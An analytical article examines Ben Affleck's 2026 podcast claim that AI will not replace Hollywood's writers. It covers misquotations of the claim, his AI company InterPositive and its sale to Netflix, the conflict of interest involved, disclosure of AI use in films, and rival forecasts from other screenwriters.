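# Ben Affleck's argument that AI will not replace Hollywood's writers

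## What Affleck said to Joe Rogan

Ben Affleck is an American actor, director and screenwriter who shared an Academy Award with Matt Damon for the script of *Good Will Hunting*. On 16 January 2026 they appeared on the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience*, and Rogan asked them what artificial intelligence would do to the film business. Affleck answered that AI would become a tool for making films more cheaply. He thought it unlikely to write anything meaningful, and he did not expect it to make whole films by itself. A clip of his answer went viral within days.

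The argument is about generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of existing work. The important kind for screenwriters is the language model, which generates text and is the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. It computes how probable each possible next fragment is given the text so far, adds a likely one, and repeats. It learns those probabilities from a very large body of human writing.

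Two unions negotiate over AI on behalf of workers it might replace. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents US film and television writers, and SAG-AFTRA represents screen actors and other performers. Both negotiate pay and working conditions with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming services. The writers went on strike in May 2023 and the actors in July. AI was one of the main issues in both strikes, and the resulting contracts restrict some uses of it.

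### The interview

Affleck and Damon had come to promote *The Rip*, a Netflix film about Miami narcotics police. They star in it, and their company, Artists Equity, produced it. The episode's description on Apple's *Ben Affleck* page puts the film's premiere on the same day. Much of the early conversation was about money and viewing habits. They described a deal in which Netflix would pay the whole crew a bonus if enough people watched the film. Damon also said that Netflix would like the plot restated several times in the dialogue because viewers are on their phones. Affleck later softened that story. *Ben Affleck Walks Back Matt Damon's 'Claim' Netflix Demanded Plot Repetition* (Cheng, 2026) reports him saying that Netflix had given him no notes on his next film, *Animals*.

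Rogan moved from the strikes to AI. In the transcript of The Joe Rogan Experience's *#2440* (2026), he lists studios that want to own an extra's digital copy forever, films written by AI, and scenes with no people in them, and asks which will be the biggest problem. Damon passed the question to Affleck as the one who knew the subject. Affleck did know it, and he also had a stake in it as the founder of InterPositive, an AI film company that Netflix bought seven weeks after the interview.

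Affleck started by comparing AI to electricity. He said electricity did some good, changed some things and killed some people, so it makes little sense to talk about such a technology in a "blanket way". But he said that what ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini writes is "really shitty", because "by its nature it goes to the mean, to the average". He also called it unreliable and said he could not stand to look at it. He allowed it one use, which was to give examples to a writer who needs, say, a way for a letter to arrive two days late.

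Affleck said "I actually don't think it's very likely" that AI will be able to "write anything meaningful". He thought it even less likely that AI would make films "from whole cloth", an idea he called "bullshit", citing Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated character that its makers present as an actress.

The words "by its nature" matter to Affleck's forecast. If language models average because of how they work, better models will too, and his complaint about today's prose will also apply to theirs. If averaging is only a fault of the models he had tried, the forecast needs other support. He offered some a few minutes later, when he said that progress in AI was levelling off. He did not say which reason he was relying on, so a critic would have to answer both.

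Affleck thought AI would take over the parts of film-making that are "expensive and burdensome". His main example was a scene set at the North Pole. The actors could wear parkas and play it somewhere convenient while the software supplied a convincing Arctic, so the production would save time and money and could "focus on the performances". He compared this to older film tricks. Spencer Tracy and Katharine Hepburn used to sit in a stationary car with a painted background moving behind them, which looked goofy, and computers later did the job better. He expected AI to do the same for the drawing of digital images, which he pictured as the work of 500 people in Singapore earning two dollars an hour. He also pointed out that film crowds have been partly artificial for years. *The Lord of the Rings* did not hire a million people to play orcs, and the stadium in *Invictus* was not full.

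Affleck briefly addressed Rogan's worry about digital copies. He said people need to protect their name and likeness, but "those laws already exist". He could not sell Rogan's picture, for example, because Rogan could sue him. He also mentioned watermarking, and said the guilds would manage the rest, as they already do with rules on how many union extras a production must use. His example involves copying a real person, so it does not cover a character like Norwood, which is not a copy of anyone identifiable.

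Affleck ended his answer by discussing the AI industry. He thought people feared that AI would wipe everything out, but that historically "adoption is slow" and incremental. He linked this to an earlier discussion of television and streaming as "marginal encroachments" on cinema-going rather than its sudden death. He said much of the alarm comes from companies that tell investors everything will change in two years because they need to justify their valuations and raise money for data centres. He claimed that GPT-5, the OpenAI model released in August 2025, was about 25 per cent better than GPT-4 and cost about four times as much in electricity and data, but he cited no source and did not say what the 25 per cent measured. He also claimed that the "vast majority" of users want AI for companionship, which he thought had no productive value and little social value, though he called this a side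 issue.

### Damon's example

Damon made a different argument with a story. In *The Smashing Machine*, Benny Safdie's film about the fighter Mark Kerr, Dwayne Johnson plays a scene in a hospital bed after an overdose. When a friend visits, Johnson's character jokes and evades until the friend presses him, then bursts into tears and pulls the sheet over his head. Damon had interviewed Johnson and asked where the scene came from. Johnson said the evasions came from his father, who had a problem with drink or drugs, and the sheet from his mother, who had pulled one over her head when a doctor told her she had stage three lung cancer.

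Damon said that an actor had searched his memory, found two events that suited the scene, and joined them. AI might learn to move Johnson's face, he argued, but no AI could draw on memory in that way. He thought good choices come from lived experience, an argument that does not rely on Affleck's complaint about averages.

But Affleck teared up at the scene before he knew anything about Johnson's parents, which is why he asked. So he was moved by what was on the screen, and the biography explained it only afterwards. His account is good evidence that lived experience can produce such a moment, but weaker evidence that nothing else can. Rogan guessed that the more common AI becomes, the more people will value things made by real people, as they still value a handmade table. On that view, knowing who made the work matters to the audience in its own right, even if AI could produce an equally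 moving scene.

### His words and the headlines

Some coverage dropped the hedge from Affleck's forecast. The words "very likely" appear in the transcript and in the quotation that Fox News printed, but Bounding Into Comics' *Ben Affleck Dismisses Fears Of AI‑Made Movies And “Actors” Like Tilly Norwood* gives the sentence as "I don't think it's going to be able to write anything meaningful". Far Out's *Ben Affleck dismisses potential existential threat of AI in Hollywood* has almost the same wording. The Independent's short video *Ben Affleck says AI ‘very unlikely’ to make meaningful films* has a second title, which says he thinks AI will "never" replace actors or screenwriters.

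"Not very likely" leaves a real chance, "very unlikely" a small one, and "never" none. In ordinary speech, "I don't think it's very likely" often means "I doubt it", so "very unlikely" is a fair paraphrase, but "never" is not, at least for the sentence about writing. A single good AI screenplay would refute the headline but would only count as evidence against the forecast.

Affleck applied the word "bullshit" to films made from scratch by AI. Far Out's headline also broadens that claim, applying the word to the whole existential threat that AI might pose to Hollywood. Affleck did not deny that anyone can create a synthetic performer, a computer-generated character presented as an actor, and he was plainly happy for computers to generate the crowd in a stadium.

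In fairness to the headline writers, Affleck was not careful throughout. Later in the same few minutes, he concluded without qualification that the technology was "always" going to rely on the human, artistic side of the work.

Reports also differ on who said what, probably because three men were talking over one another. No Film School's *Ben Affleck and Matt Damon Tear Apart the Myth of AI Replacing* attributes to Affleck the line that no AI could do what Johnson did, and to Damon the remark about real things made by real people. TechRadar's *‘I can’t stand what it writes’* attributes the line about Johnson to Damon, which fits the story Damon was telling.

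### What he had said in 2024

Affleck had already made many of these arguments fourteen months earlier. On 13 November 2024 he spoke at an investors' conference with Gerry Cardinale, whose firm RedBird Capital Partners backs Artists Equity. The interviewer, David Faber of CNBC, asked whether Netflix might one day make its own James Bond film with actors invented for each market. Affleck said this was not possible then and "highly unlikely" later, and that films would be among the last things AI replaced.

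Affleck reasoned that AI could produce excellent mock-Elizabethan verse, but "it cannot write you Shakespeare". He called it a "craftsman, at best", like an apprentice who learns to make a style of furniture by sitting beside someone and copying the technique. He said art was "knowing when to stop", which is a matter of taste, and taste would be very hard for AI to learn. He described the technology as a "library of vectors of meaning" and "transformers that interpret it in context". A vector here is a list of numbers that represents a word, and a transformer is a type of network that adjusts those numbers according to the surrounding words, so his description is reasonable for one line. But he also concluded that such systems only mix existing things and "nothing new is created". That is much harder to support, because a new mixture can be a new thing, and human writers also work with words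 and plots they did not invent.

Faber objected, "Not yet." Affleck agreed, "Yeah, not yet", then explained why it would be difficult. *Ben Affleck says AI can’t ‘replace human beings making films’* (Berger, 2024) quoted his line about nothing new but left out the concession, so his hedges were already being dropped before he spoke to Rogan.

He also made more specific predictions about AI in 2024. He said it should eventually cut production costs by 30 per cent and might allow two seasons of *House of the Dragon* in a year instead of one. It would hit visual effects companies hard ("they are in trouble"). Viewers would be able to order their own episodes, such as a 45-minute episode of *Succession*, for $30, in which Kendall gets the company and has an affair with Stewy. The result would be "a little janky", but the income might replace what the industry lost when DVD sales collapsed, provided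 someone negotiated the rights. The *House of the Dragon* remark resurfaced in October 2026, when LaBee (2026), in *Ben Affleck Made A Point About House Of The Dragon*, saw some positives in the prediction and a lot of negatives.

Affleck reached the same conclusion in 2026 but argued for it differently. He now explained AI's bad writing by averaging rather than by taste and imitation, and he could not bear to read what he had earlier considered excellent imitation. He added the GPT-5 figures, the point about levelling off, and the charge that companies spread alarm to defend their valuations. His warning to visual effects workers was now only a passing remark about rendering in Singapore.

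The *Succession* example is the hardest to reconcile with what he told Rogan, because a machine that delivers a 45-minute episode on request is doing most of what he later dismissed. The two statements are compatible only if "from whole cloth" is taken strictly. The custom episode remixes characters, actors and a world that people have already made, while a film from whole cloth would have no such source. That reading is reasonable, but it makes his position narrower than it sounds. He rules out AI as the originator of a film, but not AI that produces more of what already exists.

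Affleck was afraid at first and remembered thinking "We're finished", but he calmed down after studying the technology. *Ben Affleck drops his bold vision for AI's role in filmmaking* (The News International, 2026) reports that he told the story again in the autumn of 2026, adding that he had phoned Damon to urge that they make as many films as they could while there was time. By then he was also calling predictions of mass job losses propaganda, according to *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs* (Fore, 2026).

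### Reception

Most early responses were admiring, and some expressed surprise that an actor knew so much. BroBible called the answer "articulate and brilliant". Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against the US housing market became the subject of *The Big Short*, shared the clip and called Affleck "clearly a smart guy", according to Sanjay (2026), in *'Big Short' Investor Michael Burry Sides With Ben Affleck On AI Critique*. No Film School, a site for working film-makers, went further than Affleck and declared AI "fundamentally incapable" of writing anything truly meaningful. TechRadar's writer shared Affleck's low opinion of AI scripts but feared he was "really downplaying" the influence the technology could have in future years.

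The most useful response came from M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass. *My Boy's Wicked Smart on AI* goes through Affleck's answer almost line by line. Siegler admires Affleck and accepts the general picture of AI as one more tool for film-makers, but he disputes much of what Affleck said to support it.

Speaking as a writer, he mostly agrees with the point about averages, but he finds it too dismissive of the interesting things the tools produce. Unreliability, the complaint Burry had singled out, seems less relevant to him in a film script, where nobody is checking facts. He disagrees that AI cannot write anything meaningful, and adds that the question is subjective. He thinks AI will "obviously" make whole films at some point, and his only doubt is whether people will want to watch them once the novelty wears off.

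Siegler's objection is about what audiences will choose, whereas Affleck was talking about what AI will be able to do. If Siegler is right, Affleck's conclusion could still be right even if his forecast about the technology is wrong, but it would then depend on viewers' preferences, which can change.

Siegler thinks Affleck overlooked the people who will want to sell their likeness. Performers trying to break through may license a digital copy of themselves, and he expects stars to follow, as they did with television commercials. He is unsure how much the unions will control ("we'll see"). He agrees that adoption will be gradual, with some jobs lost and others created. But he rejects the idea that the talk of upheaval is mainly a pitch to investors, since companies in a fast-moving race have good reasons to spend heavily to win. He thinks the claim that most people use AI for companionship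 is a headline, and that the claim that it has no productive value is too dismissive. He accepts that further improvement needs ever more computing power and money.

Siegler could reject that much and still agree with the conclusion because Affleck's answer contains several claims, not all of which depend on one another. The claims also differ in kind, and evidence bears on them in different ways.

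| Claim | Kind |
|---|---|
| AI writing is bad at present | Judgment of taste |
| It is bad because language models tend by nature to the average | Statement of fact |
| AI can help a writer find a plot device | Statement of fact |
| AI is not very likely to write anything meaningful | Prediction, though "meaningful" brings in taste |
| AI will not make films from whole cloth | Prediction |
| AI will take over costly work such as locations, crowds and rendering | Prediction |
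| The law already stops people from selling someone else's likeness | Statement of fact |
| The unions will manage the use of AI | Prediction |
| New technology spreads slowly and in small steps | Statement of fact, about history |
| AI companies talk of upheaval to justify their valuations | Statement of fact, about motives |
| GPT-5 is about 25 per cent better than GPT-4 at four times the cost, and progress is levelling off | Statement of fact |
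| Most people who use AI use it for companionship | Statement of fact |
| Companionship with AI has little social value | Judgment of taste |
| AI will always rely on human artistry | Prediction |
| No AI could do what Johnson did in the hospital scene (Damon) | Prediction |
| People will value human work more as AI spreads (Rogan) | Prediction, about other people's taste |

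## The case for AI as a production tool, and Affleck's own AI company

Much of the support for Affleck's prediction that AI will take over the costly parts of film-making comes from film history. Computers replaced the moving backdrop behind Spencer Tracy's stationary car, and digital crowds replaced extras. Film-makers have long used software in post-production, the work done after shooting, which includes editing, colour, sound and visual effects. According to Duke University, computer-generated imagery caught on in the 1970s, and some uses of AI in visual effects began before audiences were aware of them. For example, AI now speeds up rotoscoping, in which an artist traces part of the live footage as a base for computer imagery.

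People who see AI as a production tool point out that much of film-making is tedious work that audiences never notice. If software can do that work cheaply, an established director can spend more on the parts that matter, and a beginner can attempt a film they couldn't have made before. Affleck was already making this case in 2024. According to CinemaBlend's *Ben Affleck Talks AI Concerns*, he expected AI to take over the "more laborious, less creative, and more costly" side of the business, which would let in more voices and help people who want to make a *Good Will Hunting*. He thinks a good film depends on a few actors in a room and someone with the taste to shape what they do, and he didn't expect AI to take over that part.

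The best examples are routine tasks, such as making prop lists and shot lists, which Newsday (2026) mentions, drawing on a report by the consultancy McKinsey. In a more ambitious use, Netflix generated a collapsing building with AI for *The Eternaut*, an Argentine science fiction series. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, said the sequence would otherwise have been too expensive. If he is right, AI took nobody's work on that sequence, because it would not have been made without AI.

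*The Brutalist* is a harder case because its makers used AI to strengthen the lead actors' Hungarian accents, and an accent is part of a performance. Film-makers are therefore not limiting AI to backgrounds and crowds. But the actors still did the acting, and the software only changed how some of it sounded, so the film does not refute Damon's claim that no AI could draw on memory as Dwayne Johnson did in his hospital scene.

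### Who else holds this view

Netflix's executives say much the same as Affleck. Elizabeth Stone, its chief product and technology officer, wrote in Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers* that innovation "should empower storytellers, not replace them". Bela Bajaria, its chief content officer, wrote that new tools should not replace the work of writers, directors, actors and crews. Both were announcing the purchase of an AI company shortly before contract talks with the Hollywood unions, so their statements are better evidence of what Netflix wanted to tell the unions than of its plans.

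Affleck told Rogan that the point of the technology was to make expensive things cheaper. Sarandos, by contrast, had argued in 2024 that there is a bigger business in making films and series 10 per cent better than in making them 50 per cent cheaper, according to The Next Web's *Netflix buys Ben Affleck’s AI filmmaking startup* (2026). The two aims are compatible, since a studio can spend what it saves on improving the film, though it can also keep the money.

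James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, has gone further into the AI business than most directors. Fore notes that he joined the board of Stability AI in 2024. Stability is best known for general-purpose tools that generate images from written prompts, the kind of product Affleck says he did not want to build. The actor Natasha Lyonne has also taken up AI, but she stresses protecting artists' rights. In the autumn of 2026, Affleck's position was closer to hers than to Cameron's.

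The argument from history has two weaknesses. First, rear projection could only put a moving street behind a car, while generative AI can produce text, pictures, voices and music, so the record of narrower tools is a poorer guide to its limits. Second, The Next Web accepted Affleck's description of the laborious work AI would remove, but pointed out that somebody currently earns a living from it.

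### How InterPositive works

Affleck founded InterPositive in 2022 to build tools of this kind. He thought the AI video models of the time didn't meet film-makers' needs. According to Fast Company's *Inside the acquisition of the Ben Affleck's AI company by Netflix*, the company repeatedly criticizes such models in its patent applications for dealing only with the finished picture and not with how a cinematographer builds a shot.

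The company started by filming its own training material on a controlled soundstage, with everything a crew would expect to find on a full production. Affleck told a GQ podcast in October 2026 that the shoot took about eight months and used many cameras, according to Europa Press' *Ben Affleck se revela como un entusiasta y experto en inteligencia artificial* (2026). He wanted the system to use the same vocabulary as directors and cinematographers. The film-data writer Stephen Follows found that one of the company's patents covers training a "captioner", a model that writes descriptions of video, to recognise "cinematic elements". If the descriptions mention things like the lens or the lighting, a model trained on them can presumably learn what a director means by asking for a different lens or different lighting.

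InterPositive then used this footage to train existing models further, to make them good at a set of specific jobs. Affleck called this "last-stage training" for open models, which developers publish for others to download and adapt. In its announcement, Netflix said the resulting model understands "visual logic and editorial consistency", meaning it has learned how film-makers compose and light shots so that they match when an editor cuts them together.

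In the next stage, the crew of each new film shoots as usual, and the system trains on the dailies, the raw footage from each day's shooting. This produces a custom model for that film that reflects its sets, actors and lighting.

The director and the effects team can use that model to repair or change what they shot. They can relight a scene if the lighting was wrong, erase the wires that held up a stunt performer, replace a background, reframe a shot that was too wide, or fill a gap in the edit where the crew missed a shot. Affleck's North Pole example is a similar use.

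A general video generator generates the people, place, light and camera movement from a typed description. They may come out differently the next time, which is a serious problem for a film that needs the same kitchen in forty shots. InterPositive, by contrast, starts from a kitchen that already exists. Affleck stressed this difference in a video that Netflix released with the announcement, saying that people think of AI as "making something from nothing" and "That's not what this is."

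The difference is real but smaller than he makes it sound. If the crew missed a shot, the software has to generate it. No Film School's *Ben Affleck’s AI Startup Reportedly Cost Netflix $600 Million* said that InterPositive was not a generative AI company. But Netflix (2026) told investors in its first-quarter report that it had bought InterPositive to give creators "a broader set of GenAI tools". Netflix's description is the better one, because the tools train on existing footage and then produce new images. They differ from other generative tools in how much real material they start from.

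### What the company has not disclosed

Affleck's main ethical claim is about training data. According to The News International, he was uncomfortable that most models had learned from the work of people he knows, and he doubted that this was a viable business. *Ben Affleck explains his 'simple' approach to AI* reports that he went further in an interview with The Hollywood Reporter, saying he would not use anything that "has learned from" copyrighted work. The company filmed its own dataset for this reason.

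But an open model has already learned what people, rooms and light look like from its developer's training data, and last-stage training on eight months of soundstage footage does not remove that knowledge. So the claim holds only if the underlying open models were also trained on licensed or uncopyrighted material. That is possible, but no one can check unless Affleck names the models, and he did not do so in Europa Press's account of the podcast.

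In its announcement, Netflix also mentions "restraints to protect creative intent" without explaining what they prevent. It says the models focus on film-making techniques rather than performances. This is reassuring for actors, but the custom model trains on dailies, which are full of their performances. A film-maker would want to know whether the model can alter a face or a line reading, and what happens to it after the film is finished.

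Little independent evidence of the tool's quality was available when the deal became public. The website No Film School had not seen it in action by mid-March 2026 and had little to judge it by except what it called a "promo-ish" video. Netflix has used the tools since then but has not shown which images they changed, so their quality is still hard to assess.

### Four years of silence and a sale

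Affleck kept InterPositive out of public view until Netflix bought it. He first incorporated it as Fin Bone LLC, and Fast Company traced several patent applications to that name that credit Affleck as the inventor. Patents are public documents, though, so the company was never completely secret. The US Patent Office granted the captioner patent in December 2025, a month before the Rogan interview. The patent lists Affleck as the inventor under his legal name, Benjamin Geza Affleck-Boldt, and InterPositive as the owner.

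Netflix announced the purchase on 5 March 2026, days after abandoning a bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, and made Affleck a senior adviser. In the same week as the announcement, it signed a first-look deal with Artists Equity. Such a deal normally gives a studio the first chance to buy a company's projects.

Reports of the team's size differ. Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) put it at "about a dozen" on the day of the announcement, and a Netflix spokesperson declined to give Fast Company any details. Netflix then confirmed to The Next Web that all 16 team members would join. Sixteen is the better figure because it comes from the buyer, and Follows also gives it.

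The price became public later. On 11 March, Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, a cash price somewhat below $600 million, with further payments to the owners if InterPositive met certain targets. Netflix disclosed the price in July in its Form 10-Q, the quarterly report that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It was $587 million in cash, according to TechRadar's *Netflix shows its love for AI once again*. mxdwn Movies' *Netflix Pays $587 Million To Purchase Ben Affleck's AI Firm InterPositive* (2026) dates the filing to "Friday, June 17", but 17 June was a Wednesday and the article appeared on 20 July, so the date must be Friday 17 July.

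Affleck said in passing on the GQ podcast that the deal was not for the reported sum and that he had not been the only owner, but he did not give another number. A company's filing with its regulator is better evidence than a passing remark by the seller. He may also have meant the earlier reports of $600 million, or his own share, which cannot be worked out from the total. GMX's *Netflix finalises acquisition of Ben Affleck's AI start-up* adds that the terms of his job as an adviser are undisclosed.

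The price is about $37 million per team member. Moneywise ranks the deal second among Netflix's acquisitions, behind the Roald Dahl Story Company. Netflix must have believed the technology would be very valuable, which is some evidence for the view that AI is a production tool, though buyers sometimes overpay.

mxdwn Movies also credits InterPositive with work on more than 300 Netflix productions. This misreads Sarandos, who said that generative AI of all kinds had played a part in roughly 300 titles, mostly in post-production. InterPositive had belonged to Netflix for about four months by then.

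The sale is hard to reconcile with Affleck's 2024 claim that AI would lower the barrier for newcomers, and with his statement in March that he looked forward to giving "the broader creative community" access. Netflix told The Next Web that it will offer the tools to its own creative partners and has no plans to sell them commercially, so newcomers without a Netflix deal will have to use other tools.

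### The conflict of interest

When Affleck spoke to Rogan on 16 January 2026, he owned part of InterPositive, a company that made the kind of tool he was describing, but he did not tell the audience. The Next Web reports that he never mentioned the company in public during its four years of secrecy, which include the interview. Damon passed the question to him as the person who knew about the subject, and listeners had no way to know about his company.

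Affleck may also have been trying to sell his AI company at the time of the interview. The Next Web, citing Deadline, traces the deal to a conversation Affleck started with Netflix executives in the autumn of 2025. The interview therefore fell between his first approach and the sale, and he was there to promote a Netflix film. Nothing suggests that he went on the podcast to raise the price, but listeners would have wanted to know that he might be selling the company to Netflix.

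The 2024 appearance has the same problem. Affleck was on stage with Cardinale, whose firm RedBird was also an original backer of InterPositive, according to Moneywise. That month, Affleck filed a patent application for a system that trains on a production's dailies. So when he warned that visual effects companies were "in trouble", he was building a product that does some of their work.

The Ankler's *Why Did Ben Affleck Start an AI Company in Secret?* criticises Hollywood stars who warn sternly about AI while quietly building AI companies. This criticism does not quite fit Affleck, because he mostly played down the danger. Jason Fisher, a former head of production at Disney+, made a more fitting complaint in April, arguing that what Affleck had left out mattered more than what he had said.

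Affleck's stake gave him a reason to want people to believe his argument. Studios are more likely to buy an AI tool if actors and writers do not see it as a threat. A system that needs real footage would also lose much of its value if a rival could produce a good film from a typed sentence. Affleck told Rogan that AI companies predict upheaval to justify their valuations. The same reasoning would lead the owner of a post-production company to predict that AI will stay in post-production.

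Affleck's stake in InterPositive does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to check his claims. Most of what he told Rogan can be checked without trusting him, including whether AI can supply a convincing Arctic setting. His stake matters more for claims that outsiders cannot test, such as what InterPositive's models were trained on and how many people a production using them still needs.

Affleck's stake can even count in his favour, because he spent four years working on the assumption that film-makers would want a tool for improving their own footage, which suggests that he believed it. He also learned a good deal about the technology. He filmed a training dataset, which very few people in Hollywood have done. He told the GQ podcast that he had taught himself to program in Python, badly by his own account, and had used his fame to visit Google and OpenAI and question their engineers.

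Affleck's AI expertise is in images. InterPositive adjusts light, backgrounds and framing, and nothing in its published descriptions concerns scripts. Running the company gives him experience relevant to his claim that AI can replace a trip to the North Pole, but it adds little to his claim that AI is unlikely to write anything meaningful. He makes the second claim as a good screenwriter who dislikes what ChatGPT gave him, and his opinion deserves attention.

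The company's documents also give a different impression from its publicity. The A.V. Club's *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means* describes a 2024 patent application that dwells on "cutting costs" and identifies where the savings would come from, which the writer takes to mean jobs. The statements by Affleck, Stone and Bajaria in Netflix's announcement do not mention cost. Affleck had discussed it openly on CNBC and with Rogan, so he can hardly have been hiding the idea, but the statements left it out when Netflix most needed the goodwill of people whose jobs might be cut.

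### *Animals* and the interviews of autumn 2026

Affleck talked about AI much more freely after the sale. On 30 September 2026 he appeared at Screentime, a Bloomberg conference in Los Angeles, to discuss *Animals*, a Netflix thriller he wrote, directed and acted in. He gave several more interviews around the film's release on 9 October.

Affleck said that he "kind of had a heart attack" when he first saw what generative AI could do. According to Europa Press, he calmed down after concluding that the people developing it had no experience of making films or of how anyone creates an image in the real world. This is less comforting than it seems, because a company can fix that inexperience by hiring film-makers, and the whole purpose of InterPositive was to fix it.

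Affleck also told The Hollywood Reporter that he got involved because if Hollywood refuses to use the technology, others will dominate it and the industry will be weaker. He would rather see it in the hands of companies that have signed union contracts and will not put people in a film without permission and payment. He was already uneasy about how some technology companies treat people's image and likeness. In January he had been less worried, telling Rogan that the laws to protect people already existed.

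His forecast about whole films also changed. He told Rogan that he did not think AI would make them from whole cloth. At Screentime he said there would never be a way to "Just type it in and make a movie that people want to see". "Never" is stronger than anything he said about writing in January, but "that people want to see" makes the claim easier to defend, because he would still be right if a computer generated a complete feature film that nobody cared to watch. Siegler had argued in his reply to the Rogan interview that the open question was the audience, and Affleck now seems to agree.

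Affleck used the word "propaganda" for the idea that AI will kill everyone, for "paperclips" (a thought experiment about an AI that destroys the world to make them), and for the forecast that half of white-collar jobs will disappear. He said that once people sit down with the technology and feel in control of it, they see "another form of computing". He also said that some productions using AI employ more people than before, but gave no figures to support this.

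People who use a tool often find it less frightening, but using it shows them only what it does now, and the forecasts Affleck dismissed are about later systems. By calling those forecasts propaganda, he also questioned the forecasters' motives. But he was by then a founder who had been paid out, with a job at Netflix and a film to sell. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss a prediction, his own would have to be dismissed too.

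Affleck does have worries about AI, mostly about education. He mentioned his children's schooling, "learned helplessness", and a 30 per cent rise over three years in the number of college A grades, for which Fore gives no source. He evidently suspects that students are getting AI to do their work. If so, AI prose, which he cannot bear to read, is good enough to earn top marks. That is consistent with his argument, since an essay can answer the question well without being meaningful in his sense. But much paid writing is closer to a student essay than to *Good Will Hunting*.

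### Whether film-makers should tell viewers

Affleck said that he had used AI "for lots of things" in *Animals*, and that the film was a good example of ethical use because it is "a very human movie". He was reluctant to give details because a film tries to create an illusion of reality, and he said a magician does not start the show by pointing out the second rabbit and the accomplice in the audience. He was a little more open in his interview with Chitwood (2026), *Ben Affleck on ‘Radically’ Reworking ‘Animals’*, which also covered what he had used AI for.

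Other directors have been more specific in public. Danny Boyle admitted to "about 30 seconds" of AI in his next Netflix film, and Andy Serkis said AI did some of the de-ageing in *The Hunt for Gollum*, according to headlines linked from GamesRadar+'s *Ben Affleck used AI for "lots of things"*.

The magician comparison is a good argument against revealing the tricks before the film, but a weaker one against revealing them in the closing credits or in an interview a month later. Visual effects companies have long published before-and-after reels once a film is out, and audiences seem to enjoy them. Affleck also told The Hollywood Reporter that AI should be invisible, and that if viewers can spot it, "you've ruined it". That is a sound rule for how an effect looks on screen, but it is not a reason to keep viewers from learning about it afterwards.

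Film-makers have better reasons for not disclosing AI use. AI is now part of so much ordinary effects software that, according to Duke University, it is increasingly hard to separate from older computer imagery. A label that covered every use would soon be on nearly every film, so viewers would learn nothing from it. A narrower label would have to separate uses that many viewers would want to know about, such as an altered voice, from uses that few would care about, such as an erased wire, and film-makers would argue about where to draw the line. AI use also carries a stigma. GamesRadar+ mentions a *Resident Evil* artist who had to deny using AI at all, and a director who admits to a trivial use may attract the same anger as one who generated half the film.

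But some viewers object to AI for reasons unrelated to illusion. They may not want to support models trained on other artists' work, or films made without a crew, and they can't act on that preference if nobody tells them a film used AI. Rogan's guess that people will pay more for things made by people also depends on buyers being able to identify them.

Affleck's case for secrecy is weaker than most because he publicly held up *Animals* as a model of ethical AI. That claim invites scrutiny, and nobody can examine it without knowing what the AI did. He was also advising the company that owns the tools and streams the film. The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals* (2026) remarked that of course he would praise his own ethics. A list of the altered shots, published after the release, would have answered that criticism better than his remark about the rabbit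 did, without spoiling the illusion for the audience.

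## Those who expect replacement and those who want AI kept out

Affleck's critics also disagree with one another. Some people in the film business expect AI to replace far more of the industry than he expects, and they either dread this or look forward to it. Others, including leaders of the WGA, share much of his low opinion of AI writing but think studios can use AI against writers anyway.

### Rhett Reese and the Seedance clip

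Within a month of the Rogan interview, Rhett Reese, one of the writers of the *Deadpool* films, responded to an AI-generated video with "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us", according to Ortutay (2026), in *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates*. The Irish director Ruairí Robinson had posted the short clip, in which copies of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fight in a post-apocalyptic wasteland. It was made with Seedance 2.0, a model that generates video from typed prompts. ByteDance, the Beijing company that created TikTok, had released the model in China. The clip drew 1.7 million views, and TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman* compared the alarm to the one over Sora 2, OpenAI's video model, the previous September.

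The studios and SAG-AFTRA complained mainly about copyright and copied faces, but Reese worried that one person at a computer would soon make films as convincing as Hollywood's. The A.V. Club's *Deadpool & Wolverine writer thinks Hollywood's "over" after seeing another crappy AI* reports that he said this in reply to a fan who told him the clip looked terrible. The novelist and screenwriter Gabriel Bergmoser quotes the rest of the reply in The Sydney Morning Herald's *This Fight Scene Shocked Hollywood. But Is AI Actually Here to Help?* Reese wrote that the film "will suck" if the person making it is no good, but "will be tremendous" if that person has Christopher Nolan's talent and taste.

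Reese expects AI to replace the crew, the sets and the budget, but he still thinks a good film needs a gifted person. He could agree with Affleck's 2024 statement that taste would be very hard for AI to learn, though the two disagree about how many other people the gifted person will need.

Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, makes a similar forecast and welcomes it. In February 2026 he predicted that within a year a capable film student could make a 90-minute drama at home in two or three weeks, without a budget or anyone's permission. He expected the film's value to then depend on how original its story was. He had already told Vanity Fair that he had "the perfect script" for an AI feature and that AI was "just a tool", according to Ganz, in *'Taxi Driver' scribe Paul Schrader has 'perfect script' for AI feature film*.

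That is good news for writers with original stories, but Schrader is less sure that most writers have them. Splice Today's *AI Will Own Hollywood* (2025) says he asked ChatGPT for film ideas in the style of various directors and concluded that its ideas were better than most screenwriters'. He also thought its script notes were better than those from studio executives.

The Seedance clip is weak evidence for such large forecasts. It shows a fight between two of the most famous men in the world, so it needs no plot and doesn't have to introduce its characters. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that the company acknowledges trouble with stable detail, distorted sound and scenes with several subjects, and a feature film has to get all of that right for an hour and a half. But Reese was predicting what the tools would soon do, so their present faults count against his forecast only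 if they last.

### Good enough and cheap

Neither Reese nor Schrader gives a full argument for replacing writers, since both still need someone with a story to tell. The more ordinary argument is that most paid writing only has to be good enough to satisfy a buyer, who may take a machine's script if it is slightly worse but vastly cheaper.

Microdramas are serials made for phone viewers, with very short episodes. In *AI 12分钟写完剧本，编剧要失业了？* ("AI writes a script in 12 minutes: will screenwriters lose their jobs?"), the reporter Wei (2026) describes a test in China of a tool that writes them. The tool turned a vague idea into a complete first draft in 12 minutes for about 80 yuan (roughly $11), far less than the rights to an original script cost. Another company says its tool does in minutes what took a writer two or three weeks.

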